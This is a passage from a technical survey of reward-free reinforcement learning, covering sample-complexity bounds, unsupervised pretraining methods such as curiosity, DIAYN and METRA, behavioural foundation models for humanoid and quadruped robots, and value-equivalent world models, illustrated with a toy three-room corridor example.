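The factor H³ partly reflects how theorists set up the problem. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assume that the transitions are the same at every step and that an episode's total reward is at most 1. Their algorithm needs about S²A/ε² episodes, and the episode length affects this number only logarithmically. On this scale, the example's error of 0.1 out of 10 becomes 0.01 out of 1, which gives 400 million episodes. Two of the three factors of H therefore come from the scale of the rewards, and the third comes from having separate transitions for each step.

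The S² remains in both settings. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, estimates that exploring once to prepare for every reward takes as many episodes as exploring afresh for each of roughly S tasks. In the example, exploring afresh for each of 100 tasks takes 4 billion episodes (100 × 40 million), the same as exploring once to prepare for every reward.

That comparison assumes the agent discards its data between tasks. If it reuses them, preparing for a long list of tasks takes much less exploration. Kaufmann and colleagues point to an algorithm for which the exploration needed for N fixed rewards grows only with the logarithm of N. At that rate, in a world of 100 states, the list would need about e¹⁰⁰ rewards, a number with 44 digits, before it required as much exploration as preparing for every possible reward. Preparing for a few thousand tasks, fixed before the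 agent explores, would therefore take much less exploration than preparing for any reward.

Episodes can also run in parallel. According to *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), a team of agents can learn the transition probabilities in H rounds of exploration, with a number of agents that grows polynomially. This takes less time, but the agents still have to run all the episodes.

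### Where the extra factor of S comes from

The lower bound by Jin and colleagues starts from a simple world that works like a lift. The agent stands in a lobby and presses one of A buttons, and the lift takes it at random to one of 100 floors. Each button makes 50 of the floors slightly more likely than the rest, with a chance of 1.1% each against 0.9%. Those 50 floors differ from button to button, and the agent doesn't know which they are.

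If the agent knows in advance that the even-numbered floors give the reward, it needs only one number per button, the chance of landing on an even floor. If the reward may be anything, someone could later place it on the 50 floors that one button favours. That button would then succeed 55% of the time, and an unrelated button about 50%. To prepare for this, the agent needs to learn which floors each button favours. It learns about only one floor per ride, so it needs about 100 times as many rides.

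In the lift world, the extra factor comes from the number of places the agent can go from the lobby. The survey attributes the factor to the need to visit every state that might be rewarded later, but that doesn't explain the lift world, where the agent starts every episode in the lobby.

The full construction has many lobbies, all leading to the same floors. The agent reaches the lobbies through a branching corridor whose layout it already knows, and a reward of 1 in a chosen lobby forces any good policy to go there first. The number of lobbies and the number of floors both grow in proportion to S, which gives S²A/ε². After its ride, the agent stays on its floor and collects that floor's reward for the rest of the episode, so the loss from a small mistake in choosing the button is multiplied by about H. To keep the total loss below ε, the agent needs estimates H times as accurate, which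 take H² times as much data.

Ridel and Cohen obtain the last factor of H by letting the agent wait before it sets off. In their version, the buttons' odds change at every time step, and some of the possible rewards require the agent to leave at a particular moment. Each lobby then contains a separate puzzle for each possible arrival time. One episode gives information about only one of these puzzles, because the agent can't return to a lobby after its ride.

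### Amounts of data and amounts of memory

A transition table has a row for each state and action and a column for each next state, so it has S²A entries. The example world has a separate table for each of ten steps, which makes 400,000 entries in total. The lower bound is H²/ε² = 10,000 episodes per entry. Because the bound is on episodes, it does not by itself show that an agent ready for every reward has to store the whole table.

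However, the bound applies to the data an agent must collect, and the agent may need much less memory to store what it learns. For example, estimating a coin's bias to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 flips, but the result can be recorded in two digits. The bound also describes the worst case among worlds of a given size, and some worlds are much simpler. The table for the corridor with the lamp has 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 entries, but one short rule for the rooms and another for the lamp describe that world completely.

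The proof contains a more direct argument about what the agent knows. Jin and colleagues draw each button's odds from a list of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of floors. They show that an observer can identify the right candidate by giving the agent suitable rewards and looking at the policies it returns. An agent that returns a good policy for every reward in the lift world therefore has this information in some form, perhaps as a table or just as the raw recordings. The argument doesn't apply to more regular worlds, where there is less to know, or to agents that serve only a few rewards.

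In the work of Jin, Kaufmann, Ridel and their co-authors, the agents all estimate the transition table explicitly. This is a convenient way to plan for any reward, but none of them proves that it is the only way. An alternative already exists for a fixed list of N rewards, where Ridel and Cohen describe a model-free algorithm that needs a number of episodes that grows with log N.

### Worlds with known features

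A bound that grows with S² is useless for a robot with a camera, because the number of possible images is astronomical. Theorists remove S by assuming that the world has some regularity. The most common assumption is the linear MDP, in which a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), describes each combination of state and action, and

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

The agent knows φ from the start but not μ or θ. Each action can be read as mixing d basic patterns of outcome in proportions given by φ.

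The corridor with a fair-coin lamp fits the definition with d = 3. It has 12 state-action pairs but only three possible outcomes: the agent is next in A, B or C, and in each case a coin sets the lamp. The vector φ records which room comes next, so "right" in A and "stay" in B have the same features.

The second half of the definition limits the task family to rewards that are weighted sums of the features, as with successor features. Staying in B has the same features whether the lamp is on or off, so the task "be in B while the lamp is on" is outside the family.

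Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough in a linear MDP, regardless of the number of states and actions. While exploring, their agent rewards itself for trying actions whose features point in directions it has rarely seen. Once the real reward is given, the agent works backwards from the last time step, using regression on the recorded data to fit values to the features. It never builds a transition table, although the features already describe much of how the world works.

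Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the leading term to d²H⁵/ε² in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*. They also proved that even an agent that knows its one reward from the start needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case. So, apart from factors of H, preparing for every permitted reward takes no more episodes than preparing for one. Their agent groups the possible features by how easily any policy can reach them and collects less data on the groups that are harder to reach, much as the earlier algorithms did with rare states.

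The penalty for preparing for every reward disappears in linear MDPs because even a single reward requires more data there. A table is a linear MDP with d = SA, so the 100-state example has d = 400 and d² = 160,000. In the tabular setting, the data needed scales with SA = 400 for one reward and with S²A = 40,000 for all rewards together. The worst linear MDPs with 400 features are harder than any table with 400 state-action pairs, even for an agent with one task.

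A related assumption, the linear mixture MDP, places no restriction on the rewards. The designer supplies d complete models of how the world might work, and the true world is a combination of them with unknown weights. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a lower bound of H²d/ε² for this case. The agent can prepare for any reward with relatively little exploration because the designer has already done most of the modelling.

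### Features the agent has to find

In practice, the agent doesn't start with the right features. A low-rank MDP has the same transition formula as a linear MDP, but the agent must also learn φ. A block MDP is a special case in which each observation can come from only one of m hidden states. For instance, thousands of different camera images might show a robot's gripper in the same position. The agent can learn to decode images into hidden states, and the amount of data it needs then grows with m instead of the number of images.

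The fair-coin corridor is a block MDP with three hidden states, the rooms, because the lamp's setting doesn't affect what happens next. If the lamp keeps its setting nine times in ten, there are six hidden states, one for each combination of room and lamp setting. The usual definition also requires the reward to depend only on the hidden state and the action, so with the fair coin, the task of being in B while the lamp is on is again excluded.

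*Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (2023) proves that the worst low-rank worlds require more data than linear ones, by at least a factor of the number of actions, because the agent has to try different actions to discover the features.

The dependence on the number of states can also return. *Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers low-rank worlds with n states and unknown features, and cites a lower bound that grows with nA/ε². This is far smaller than n²A/ε², but still too large to be useful when n is the number of possible images. Results that avoid n altogether assume that the designer supplies a set of candidate features that includes the right ones. Without such a set, the agent has to learn each state's features separately.

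### Where the guarantees fail

Wang and colleagues proved that reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic world, when the features are assumed only to express the best policy's values as weighted sums and not to describe the transitions. Under this weaker assumption, a polynomial number of episodes is enough in a deterministic world with one known reward. A polynomial number is also enough for every reward if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state, so the difficulty lies in reaching the informative states.

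Wang and colleagues infer that features for reward-free learning might have to "encode model information". Features that are good enough for one task's values can fail when the task is still unknown, so this inference bears on whether an agent for many tasks needs knowledge of its world. But the researchers compare only two assumptions, and their result doesn't show that every workable set of features contains a model.

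The assumptions also have to hold closely. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, if the transitions are only approximately low-rank, existing algorithms have an error that more data can't remove. The survey adds that such guarantees are largely absent for neural networks of ordinary width trained in the usual way.

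## Unsupervised pretraining for control

Exploration algorithms with theoretical guarantees count visits to each state or start with features that describe the world well. A robot learning from camera images can't do either, so researchers first pretrain it on an intrinsic reward, a substitute for task reward that it computes from its own experience, and then give it a real task. This pretraining needs no task, but the intrinsic reward still determines which parts of the world matter to the agent and which it can ignore.

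### Substitutes for reward

Curiosity methods train a model to predict the agent's next observation and give the agent more reward when the prediction is further off. As the model improves, familiar places stop giving reward and the agent moves on. This fails when observations are random. Suppose the agent could see the corridor's coin-flip lamp only from room C. The best possible forecast is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25, so the agent would stay in C watching the lamp.

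An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a lamp that switches on and off at random, and there are several ways to avoid this. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes a model that predicts learned features, which are trained by inferring the agent's action from two successive observations. The lamp doesn't help with that inference, so the features don't need to include it. Disagreement methods train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. All the models eventually predict a probability of 0.5 that the lamp is on, so it no longer earns a reward. In random network distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed, and the agent is rewarded where the outputs differ. The difference shrinks for anything the agent sees often, so both lamp settings soon earn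 little reward.

Coverage methods reward the agent for spreading its time over as many different states as possible. One of them, APT, gives a higher reward when a state's features are far from those of its nearest neighbours in a sample of past experience. In the corridor, an agent trained this way would divide its time between the rooms. On a robot with many joints, however, every new posture counts as a new state. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) tested such methods on a simulated four-legged "ant" whose state has 29 dimensions. The methods failed to explore the whole floor because the ant has endless combinations of joint angles and positions to try.

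Skill discovery methods train a set of policies instead of a single explorer. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", the agent draws a skill z at random and follows it for an episode, while a second network q tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward is higher when the guess is better:

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. Training on this reward raises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill. With eight equally likely skills, the maximum is three bits. But a robot can reach this maximum by standing still in eight slightly different postures. Mutual information depends on whether the skills can be told apart, not on how far apart they are, so the agent has little reason to move far.

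### Skills that cover distance in time

METRA replaces mutual information with a measure that grows with temporal distance, the number of steps on the shortest path from one state to another. An encoder φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and a skill z is a direction in that space. After some simplifications, the reward for a step from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where φ(s) and φ(s′) may be at most 1 apart

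Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total distance moved in direction z. Since φ can change by at most 1 per step, only states many steps apart can have very different codes. In a corridor of 20 rooms where the agent can walk both ways, the best one-number code is the room's position, and the two skills are walking to either end. Encoding the lamp does not help, because the codes for its two settings can differ by at most 1, and it behaves the same way whichever skill the agent follows, so on average it adds nothing to the reward.

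Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. Only METRA learned to move a quadruped and a humanoid around using camera images alone, though the researchers had coloured the floor so that the images would show the robot's location. The agent can also reach a goal g without further training by choosing the skill that points from φ(s) to φ(g). This gave the best results on all five goal-reaching tasks in the comparison.

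The method assumes that distances are roughly the same in both directions. In the 20-room corridor where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first room, the agent can return to the first room from any other in one step, so φ must place every room within 1 of the first. An agent starting in the first room can therefore earn no more by walking to the twentieth room than by stopping in the second. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using a distance that depends on direction.

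### Two early benchmarks

In 2021 researchers could not easily tell which of these substitutes worked best, because each group used its own tasks and training methods. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods under the same conditions. An agent controlled a two-legged walker, a quadruped or a robot arm for up to 2 million steps without a task. It then had 100,000 steps to learn one of four tasks for that body, such as running or reaching a target. A score of 100% meant matching a standard agent that had trained on the task for 2 million steps.

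The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. When agents received the robot's state directly, most kinds of pretraining worked about as well as starting from an untrained network. Pretraining helped more with camera images, although most methods scored 20–50% lower with images than with direct state. Skill discovery did worse overall than curiosity and coverage. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining did not help or made results worse.

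*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) surpassed those scores, reporting near-optimal performance from images with an agent that learns a model of its environment. The benchmark suits such an agent because the environment barely changes between pretraining and testing, so a model learned during pretraining is still correct during testing.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, kept the data from pretraining and discarded the agent. In their procedure, ExORL, an agent first explores without a task and records 1 million steps. The researchers then choose a reward function and calculate its value at each recorded step. Finally, a new agent learns from the labelled data without acting in the world.

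Yarats and colleagues compared recordings of the walker from an agent exploring without a task with recordings from an agent learning to stand. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, a new agent trained on the exploratory recordings performed 106% better than one trained on the standing recordings. A mixture with 25% exploratory recordings worked nearly as well as exploratory recordings alone on tasks other than the one the rest of the mixture came from. TD3, a standard algorithm with no special provision for learning from recordings, usually beat algorithms designed for that purpose. Yarats and colleagues think this is because varied data have fewer gaps where TD3 has to guess.

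Too much exploration could also make the data worse. On the robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight intrinsic rewards. The exploring agents pushed the arm out of its workspace, where no task gave any reward, while the random agent kept the hand near its starting position.

The zero-shot tests described earlier also start from exploratory recordings, but they replace separate training for each task with a prompt. Recordings can preserve information that a trained network omits. Even if a curious agent's features leave out the lamp, its recordings still include images of it, so a later learner can recover the lamp's setting as long as the agent visited the places that matter.

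### What mutual-information skills leave out

A set of skills would prepare an agent for every reward if it contained an optimal policy for each one. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that maximising mutual information does not in general produce such a set. Their argument uses the same picture as the triangle of achievable room times from the discussion of successor features. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some such reward.

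The skills that maximise mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But except in special cases where several corners are equally far from the average, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, and giving the agent room for more only produces duplicates. The number of corners can be much larger, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states.

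This can happen even in the three-room corridor. In this version there is no lamp, γ is 0.5, and each episode starts in a random room. The agent can still only stay or go right, which gives four policies that use the rooms differently. The table shows the discounted time each policy spends in each room, averaged over the three starting rooms.

| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | A reward for which it is best | Share of skill draws |
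|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 in A, 0.5 in B | 0% |
| Leave A, stay in B | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 in B | 48% |
| Stay in A, leave B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 in A, 1 in C | 52% |
| Always right | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1 in C | 0% |

Mutual information is highest when the agent uses only the two middle policies, in nearly equal proportions. The agent then never uses "always right", although it is the best way to reach C. If the task is to be in C, an agent that can only choose among its learned skills will collect 1 instead of 1.17.

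Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a more favourable result, about using the skills as a starting point for further learning. Suppose the agent begins with the average behaviour of its skills, and an adversary then picks the reward. The agent adapts, and its total cost is

(reward lost after adapting) + (information distance from the starting behaviour to the adapted behaviour)

The information distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average behaviour of the mutual-information skills minimises the worst possible cost.

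The adversary does best by picking a policy far from the agent's starting point and rewarding the states where that policy spends more time than the agent does. The agent's penalty then equals the distance from its starting point to that policy. The safest starting point is therefore the one that minimises the distance to the farthest policy, and a theorem from information theory shows that this is the average that maximises mutual information. In the corridor, this average spends about 25% of its time in A, 33% in B and 42% in C. All four policies, including the two that the agent never learned, are within about 0.1 bits of it.

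The guarantee assumes a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and no errors from neural networks. Its strongest assumption is that the agent can adapt by changing its distribution over states directly and exactly, in a single step, without counting the effort of finding out which actions would produce the new distribution. Real agents adjust network weights and have to explore to learn the effects. The poor results of skill discovery in URLB therefore don't contradict the theorem, since that benchmark measured average performance after ordinary training.

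The limit on the number of skills doesn't apply to pretrained agents in general. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, searched the task vectors of a pretrained forward-backward agent for policies that were good at a task and different from one another. Such a collection could help a robot with a damaged leg if it includes a gait that doesn't use that leg. The search adjusted 50 numbers per policy, whereas earlier methods adjusted all the weights of a network. Its advantage over earlier methods was modest for walking and running. On harder tasks with rare rewards, such as moving a cube, it produced a varied collection while the earlier methods found almost nothing.

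### What the agent cannot influence

The agent has no effect on the lamp in the corridor, so its actions carry no information about the lamp. Pretraining methods that learn by inferring actions can therefore discard the lamp, and some researchers consider this their main benefit.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) divides the state into a part that interacts with the agent's actions and a part that changes independently of them. The first part includes objects the agent can move and obstacles that block its way, while the second might include the lighting or the cars on the far side of a divided motorway. The paper's algorithm, AC-State, takes two observations some number of steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. It also limits how much information its encoding can carry,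 which removes anything that doesn't help with the prediction.

Predicting across several steps is essential. In a long corridor where every action is a step left or right, labeling the rooms 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on is enough to tell which way any single step went, so a one-step model can merge rooms that are three apart. Training the model on longer trips as well prevents this, because merging those rooms would make a walk of three rooms in one direction look the same as a return to the start.

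Lamb and colleagues prove that their method finds the smallest code that contains everything needed for control. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic effects on the controllable part of the world, that each observation identifies the state, and that the agent collects its data with a policy that does not depend on the uncontrollable part. In experiments, the method located a robot arm despite changes in lighting and background, and found the agent's position in a maze shared with other agents. Many experiments needed only a few thousand steps of experience.

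"Everything needed for control" means everything needed to reach any configuration of the controllable part. The result doesn't depend on a reward, but it does depend on what the agent can do. If the corridor had a light switch, the method would have to keep information about the lamp. The result also doesn't cover rewards that depend on something the agent can't influence.

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) worked out which objectives are sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. In the table, Z is the agent's code for a state and A is its action.

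| What the code must help predict | Quantity maximised | What the code may drop | Enough for every reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next code, from the current code and action | I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) | Fresh random noise | Yes |
| A later code, from the current code alone | I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ) | Things that a single action sets completely | No |
| The action, from the current code and a later one | I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ), given Zₜ | Things the agent doesn't influence | No |

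They tested the theory on a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained each code on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent that saw only the code. The action-predicting code didn't record the fruit's position precisely, since the agent doesn't control the fruit. Agents that used this code learned more slowly and scored lower. In a variant where the paddle had a gripper that opened and closed, the code trained without actions contained almost no information about whether the gripper was open. Adding coloured circles to the background made both failures worse. The code that predicted its own next value worked in every case.

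Rakelly and colleagues give the more serious example of a self-driving car waiting at a red light. The car doesn't control the light, so its learned representation may omit the colour, and the car may drive through. Requiring the representation to predict the current reward as well doesn't solve the problem in general, because two states can give the same reward now and still require different actions.

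The corridor's fair-coin lamp is fresh noise at every step, so even the forward-predicting code may drop it without harming the agent's choice of actions. The code has to keep the lamp that holds its setting nine times in ten, because that lamp's present setting helps to predict the next one. In the earlier task that gives a reward of 0.6 in C and 1 in B while this lamp is on, the best action in B depends on the lamp. With γ = 0.9, being in B is worth about 6.6 on average to an agent that can see the lamp. An agent whose code omits it does best to leave for C at once, which is worth 5.9.

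This result supports the idea that readiness for every reward requires a world model, because only the objective that captures how the world changes works for every reward. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that no code with less information would be enough. Their theorem also assumes data from every state and perfect optimisation. And "every reward" includes many that nobody would set. A forward-predicting code has to track the cars across the motorway divider as carefully as the agent's own lane, even though only an odd reward would depend on those cars.

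### Planning with a learned model

An agent can plan directly with forward prediction. An encoder turns each observation into a short code, and a model predicts the next code from the current code and action. When a task arrives, the agent learns to estimate the reward from the code, tries sequences of actions in the model and carries out the most promising one. Unlike a forward-backward agent, it has to do this computation after it receives the task, but it isn't restricted to policies it has already trained.

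A model trained only to predict its own encodings of states could give every state the same encoding, so it needs a safeguard such as the penalty in RLDP. Training the model to reconstruct whole images also prevents this, but the model then uses capacity on every visible detail.

Model-based pretraining can work well when the environment stays the same, as the URLB results show, but it is harder with a complicated body. In the METRA experiments, the main rival on goal-reaching tasks was LEXA, which explores where its learned models disagree and trains a goal-reaching policy on the resulting data. LEXA did reasonably well on three of the five tasks but poorly with the ant and the humanoid. Park and colleagues suspect that the movements of these two bodies were too complex for the model to capture fully. METRA did better by learning only the slow, large-scale part of the dynamics, which was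 enough for those goals but would not be for every reward.

### Humanoids, quadrupeds and the limits of "any reward"

Pretrained agents of this kind now control simulated humanoids and real robots. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) introduced FB-CPR, the method behind the Meta Motivo agent. FB-CPR trains forward-backward representations while a simulated humanoid practises, and uses motion-capture recordings without task or reward labels to keep the practice close to human movement. Without further training, the agent can imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximise a reward, and it achieved state-of-the-art performance on a variety of tasks.

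The recordings solve an exploration problem, because most ways of moving a humanoid's joints make it fall. They also narrow the task family, since the agent has trouble with movements that are rare in the recordings, such as those on the ground, whether it is prompted with a movement to copy or a reward. Its behaviour looks more human than that of agents trained only to maximise reward, although falling and standing sometimes look unnatural.

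The agent's sensors narrow the family of rewards further. The agent perceives only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects. In the corridor example, a reward that depends on the lamp is outside the family whatever features the agent learns, because it can't sense the lamp.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) brought the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. One policy takes as its prompt a movement to track, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise, and a short search over task vectors can adapt it further. To help policies trained in simulation work on the real robot, the researchers added reward terms and varied the simulator's physics during training. Both changes affect how the agent responds to a prompt. The added terms count alongside the user's reward, and varied physics favours behaviour that works tolerably under many conditions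 over behaviour that is ideal under one.

These agents also need prompts expressed in terms of bodies and movements. *OMG* (2026), which translates speech, text and other human commands into motions for a robot to follow, describes these agents' skills as close to low-level execution. An agent called a "behavioural foundation model" may not accept rewards at all. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to a much wider class of controllers, including some that learn mainly by copying motion capture one pose at a time.

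Large motion-capture collections aren't readily available for four-legged robots. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a forward-backward agent for a quadruped entirely on its own experience in simulation. When the agent practised random task vectors, its experience became less varied over time and it learned to drag its feet. The researchers added a second value function that favours natural movement, so that each policy maximises

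(score for the prompted task) + λ × (score for natural movement)

where λ sets the weight of the second score. This reduced the foot-dragging, but exploration got worse, probably because standing still scores well as natural movement.

The solution was to estimate how often the robot had visited each kind of state and to choose rarely visited states more often as practice goals. This spreads the robot's experience more evenly and keeps pushing it towards the edge of what it can do. The method beat other ways of exploring in simulated tasks, and the policies then worked on a real quadruped without further training. Hu and colleagues believe this is the first forward-backward agent on a real robot to be trained without outside recordings.

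Even without human recordings, the designers' preferences shape the agent. They define natural movement, choose λ, and can measure variety on only the parts of the state they consider relevant. A user can prompt the robot with any reward that its features can express, but the resulting policy is a compromise between that reward and the designers' idea of how a quadruped should move. For example, the second score would work against a user who wanted the robot to drag its feet.

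## How the range of adequate models narrows as tasks are added

Rakelly and colleagues showed that a code trained to predict its own next value is enough for every reward, but they could only conjecture that nothing less is enough. One way to argue for necessity is to count the models that would serve an agent equally well and see how many remain as its tasks become more varied. Another is to work out what an agent must remember if it learns about its situation before it learns its task.

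### Models that give the same updates

An agent that plans with a model can tolerate errors that never affect its plans. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. For them, a model consists of rewards r and transition probabilities P. A planner uses the model to update a function v, which assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the update is

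(T v)(s) = average over π's actions a in s of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Repeating this update from any starting function converges to the value function of π. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. If a planner uses only those updates, a model that is value equivalent to the true one works as well as the true one.

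Suppose the three-room corridor has no lamp and a slippery floor, so that every action can lead to every room. From B, "right" takes the agent to C with probability 0.4, leaves it in B with probability 0.5 and sends it back to A with probability 0.1. The agent already knows the rewards, so if v is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, the update depends only on the chance of reaching C. Any model that puts this at 0.4 is adequate, even if it splits the remaining 0.6 equally between A and B. If we add a second function that is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, an adequate model must also give B its correct probability of 0.5, which leaves 0.1 for A.

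With three states and two actions, the transition table has six rows. The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so each row has two free numbers and the table has 12 free numbers in total. If the policies together cover both actions in every state, each new function fixes one free number per row.

| Functions that the model must update correctly | Free numbers left | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
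| None | 12 | 18 |
| One that is not constant | 6 | 12 |
| A second, independent of the first and of constants | 0 | 6 |

The last column comes from a formula by Grimm and colleagues, who prove that the number of free numbers is at most

|S|(|S||A| − mk)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and k is the number of linearly independent functions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Likewise, m is the number of policies that are independent in a similar sense, state by state, and it can't exceed |A|. In the example, m is 2.

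The bound is looser than the exact count because the proof allows the rows of the table to contain any real numbers and ignores the fact that they add up to 1. Every valid row gives a constant function the same average, so a model gets the constant function right without any effort. With all actions covered, and k functions that are independent of each other and of constants, the exact count is |S||A|(|S| − 1 − k). (Grimm and colleagues do give the correct figure of 12 for an unconstrained table.)

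Even fewer functions may be enough if some transitions are impossible. On a dry floor, where "right" in B always leads to C, one function can determine the whole row of transition probabilities. If the function is higher in C than in any other state, its average after that action is the highest possible, and only a model that is certain of C can match that average.

Adding policies or functions never makes an inadequate model adequate, and the true model is always adequate. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, or none if the agent's models are too simple to express it. But a larger set doesn't always rule out more models. A new function that is a weighted sum of old ones has no effect, and if no policy ever chooses "stay", the rows for that action remain unconstrained however many functions are added.

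### From functions to tasks

Planning for a task produces these functions, though they are not tasks. Suppose an agent starts with v = 0 and the reward depends only on the state. The first update gives the reward, and the second requires the average reward at the next state. A model that predicts this average correctly for every possible reward must have the correct transition probabilities. But if the rewards depend only on the room and the policies ignore the lamp, a model of the original corridor can leave the lamp permanently on without affecting any plan.

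This makes the link between tasks and models precise, but only for agents that plan with a model. A forward-backward agent returns a policy without planning, so the argument doesn't show that it needs a transition table. A planner can choose the right action despite an incorrect update, so correct updates are sufficient for good planning but not always necessary.

Grimm and colleagues were more interested in using their result the opposite way, to let an agent with limited memory ignore what its planning doesn't need. Suppose a model of the slippery corridor can store only one number per row, the chance of staying in the same room, and must split the rest equally between the other two rooms. Ordinary training makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible under the model, so for "right" in B the model stores 0.5, which gives C a chance of 0.25 instead of 0.4. If the only function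 that matters is 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, storing 0.2 is better. The model is then wrong about A and B but gives C exactly 0.4.

Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained in the ordinary way in a four-room grid, a game of catching a falling object and a pole-balancing task. The advantage was especially large when the models had little capacity. Later methods still use models that don't have to predict everything accurately. In *VPFlow* (2026), an agent that learns to reach goals uses a model whose predicted states must have the right values but can differ from the actual future states.

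The agent's limitations can also reduce what its model must contain. If the agent can represent only value functions that are weighted sums of d features, a model that updates those d features correctly is as good for that agent as the true model, whatever the reward. For some rewards, though, the agent may be unable to represent the best policy's values.

### One reward can leave many models

This requirement is strict because a model has to update each function correctly for every policy in the set, even if that function is not the policy's value. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relaxed it in *Proper Value Equivalence*. A proper value equivalent model only has to give each policy the correct value function. They prove that if a model does this for every deterministic policy (one that never randomises), then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment.

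Such a model can still be wrong about how the world works. In the dry corridor without a lamp, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in C, a model could be correct except that "stay" in B sends the agent back to A. A deterministic policy that chooses "stay" in B never gets from A or B to C, so both rooms are worth 0 in the model and in reality. A policy that chooses "right" in B never uses the incorrect transition. The model therefore gives every deterministic policy its correct value, and a planner that uses it will correctly go to C.

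Now suppose the reward is 1 in B and 0.6 in C. In reality, an agent in B should stay there for a return of 10, since leaving for C returns only 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. In the faulty model, the agent can't remain in B, and alternating between A and B returns only about 5.3. The planner therefore leaves for C and loses 3.6 because of an error that was harmless in the earlier task.

Randomised policies can expose the error without a new reward. Suppose the agent always goes right from A and tosses a coin between "stay" and "right" in B. On the original task, the value of B is then about 8.2 in reality and 7.6 in the model.

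Testing every policy, including random ones, may still not be enough to identify the true model. If the original corridor has its fair-coin lamp and only C gives a reward, C is worth 10 under every policy, whether the lamp is on or off. A model can therefore predict anything about the lamp on a step that ends in C. It must be more accurate in A and B, where a policy might go right only when the lamp is on. In a four-room grid, Grimm and colleagues found a model with many diagonal moves that the real environment doesn't allow. The errors cancelled out, so the values were still correct for every policy.

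A sufficiently varied set of rewards removes this freedom. If a model gives a policy the right value for every reward on the states, it also gives the right successor table for that policy. The individual transitions can be recovered from that table, as in the earlier corridor example, so the policies "always stay" and "always right" are enough to determine the whole transition table. With only one reward, parts of the transition table can remain undetermined no matter how many policies are used.

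These results concern exact values. Grimm and colleagues leave open how errors in the values affect the guarantees, so the theory doesn't specify how accurate a model must be if the agent only needs nearly optimal policies. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) doesn't require a complete set of functions and policies, but it addresses the different problem of extracting a model from an agent's action values, policy and reward.

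### What MuZero's model gets right

The program MuZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, and Atari games at a level that was then state of the art, by planning with a model it had learned itself. One network turns the current observation into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an action, and a third estimates the value of a hidden state and the probability that the agent will choose each action. MuZero uses all three in Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones.

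*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that MuZero learns its transitions only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, and is not trained to match future observations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such a model can predict values correctly while being wrong about what the agent will see.

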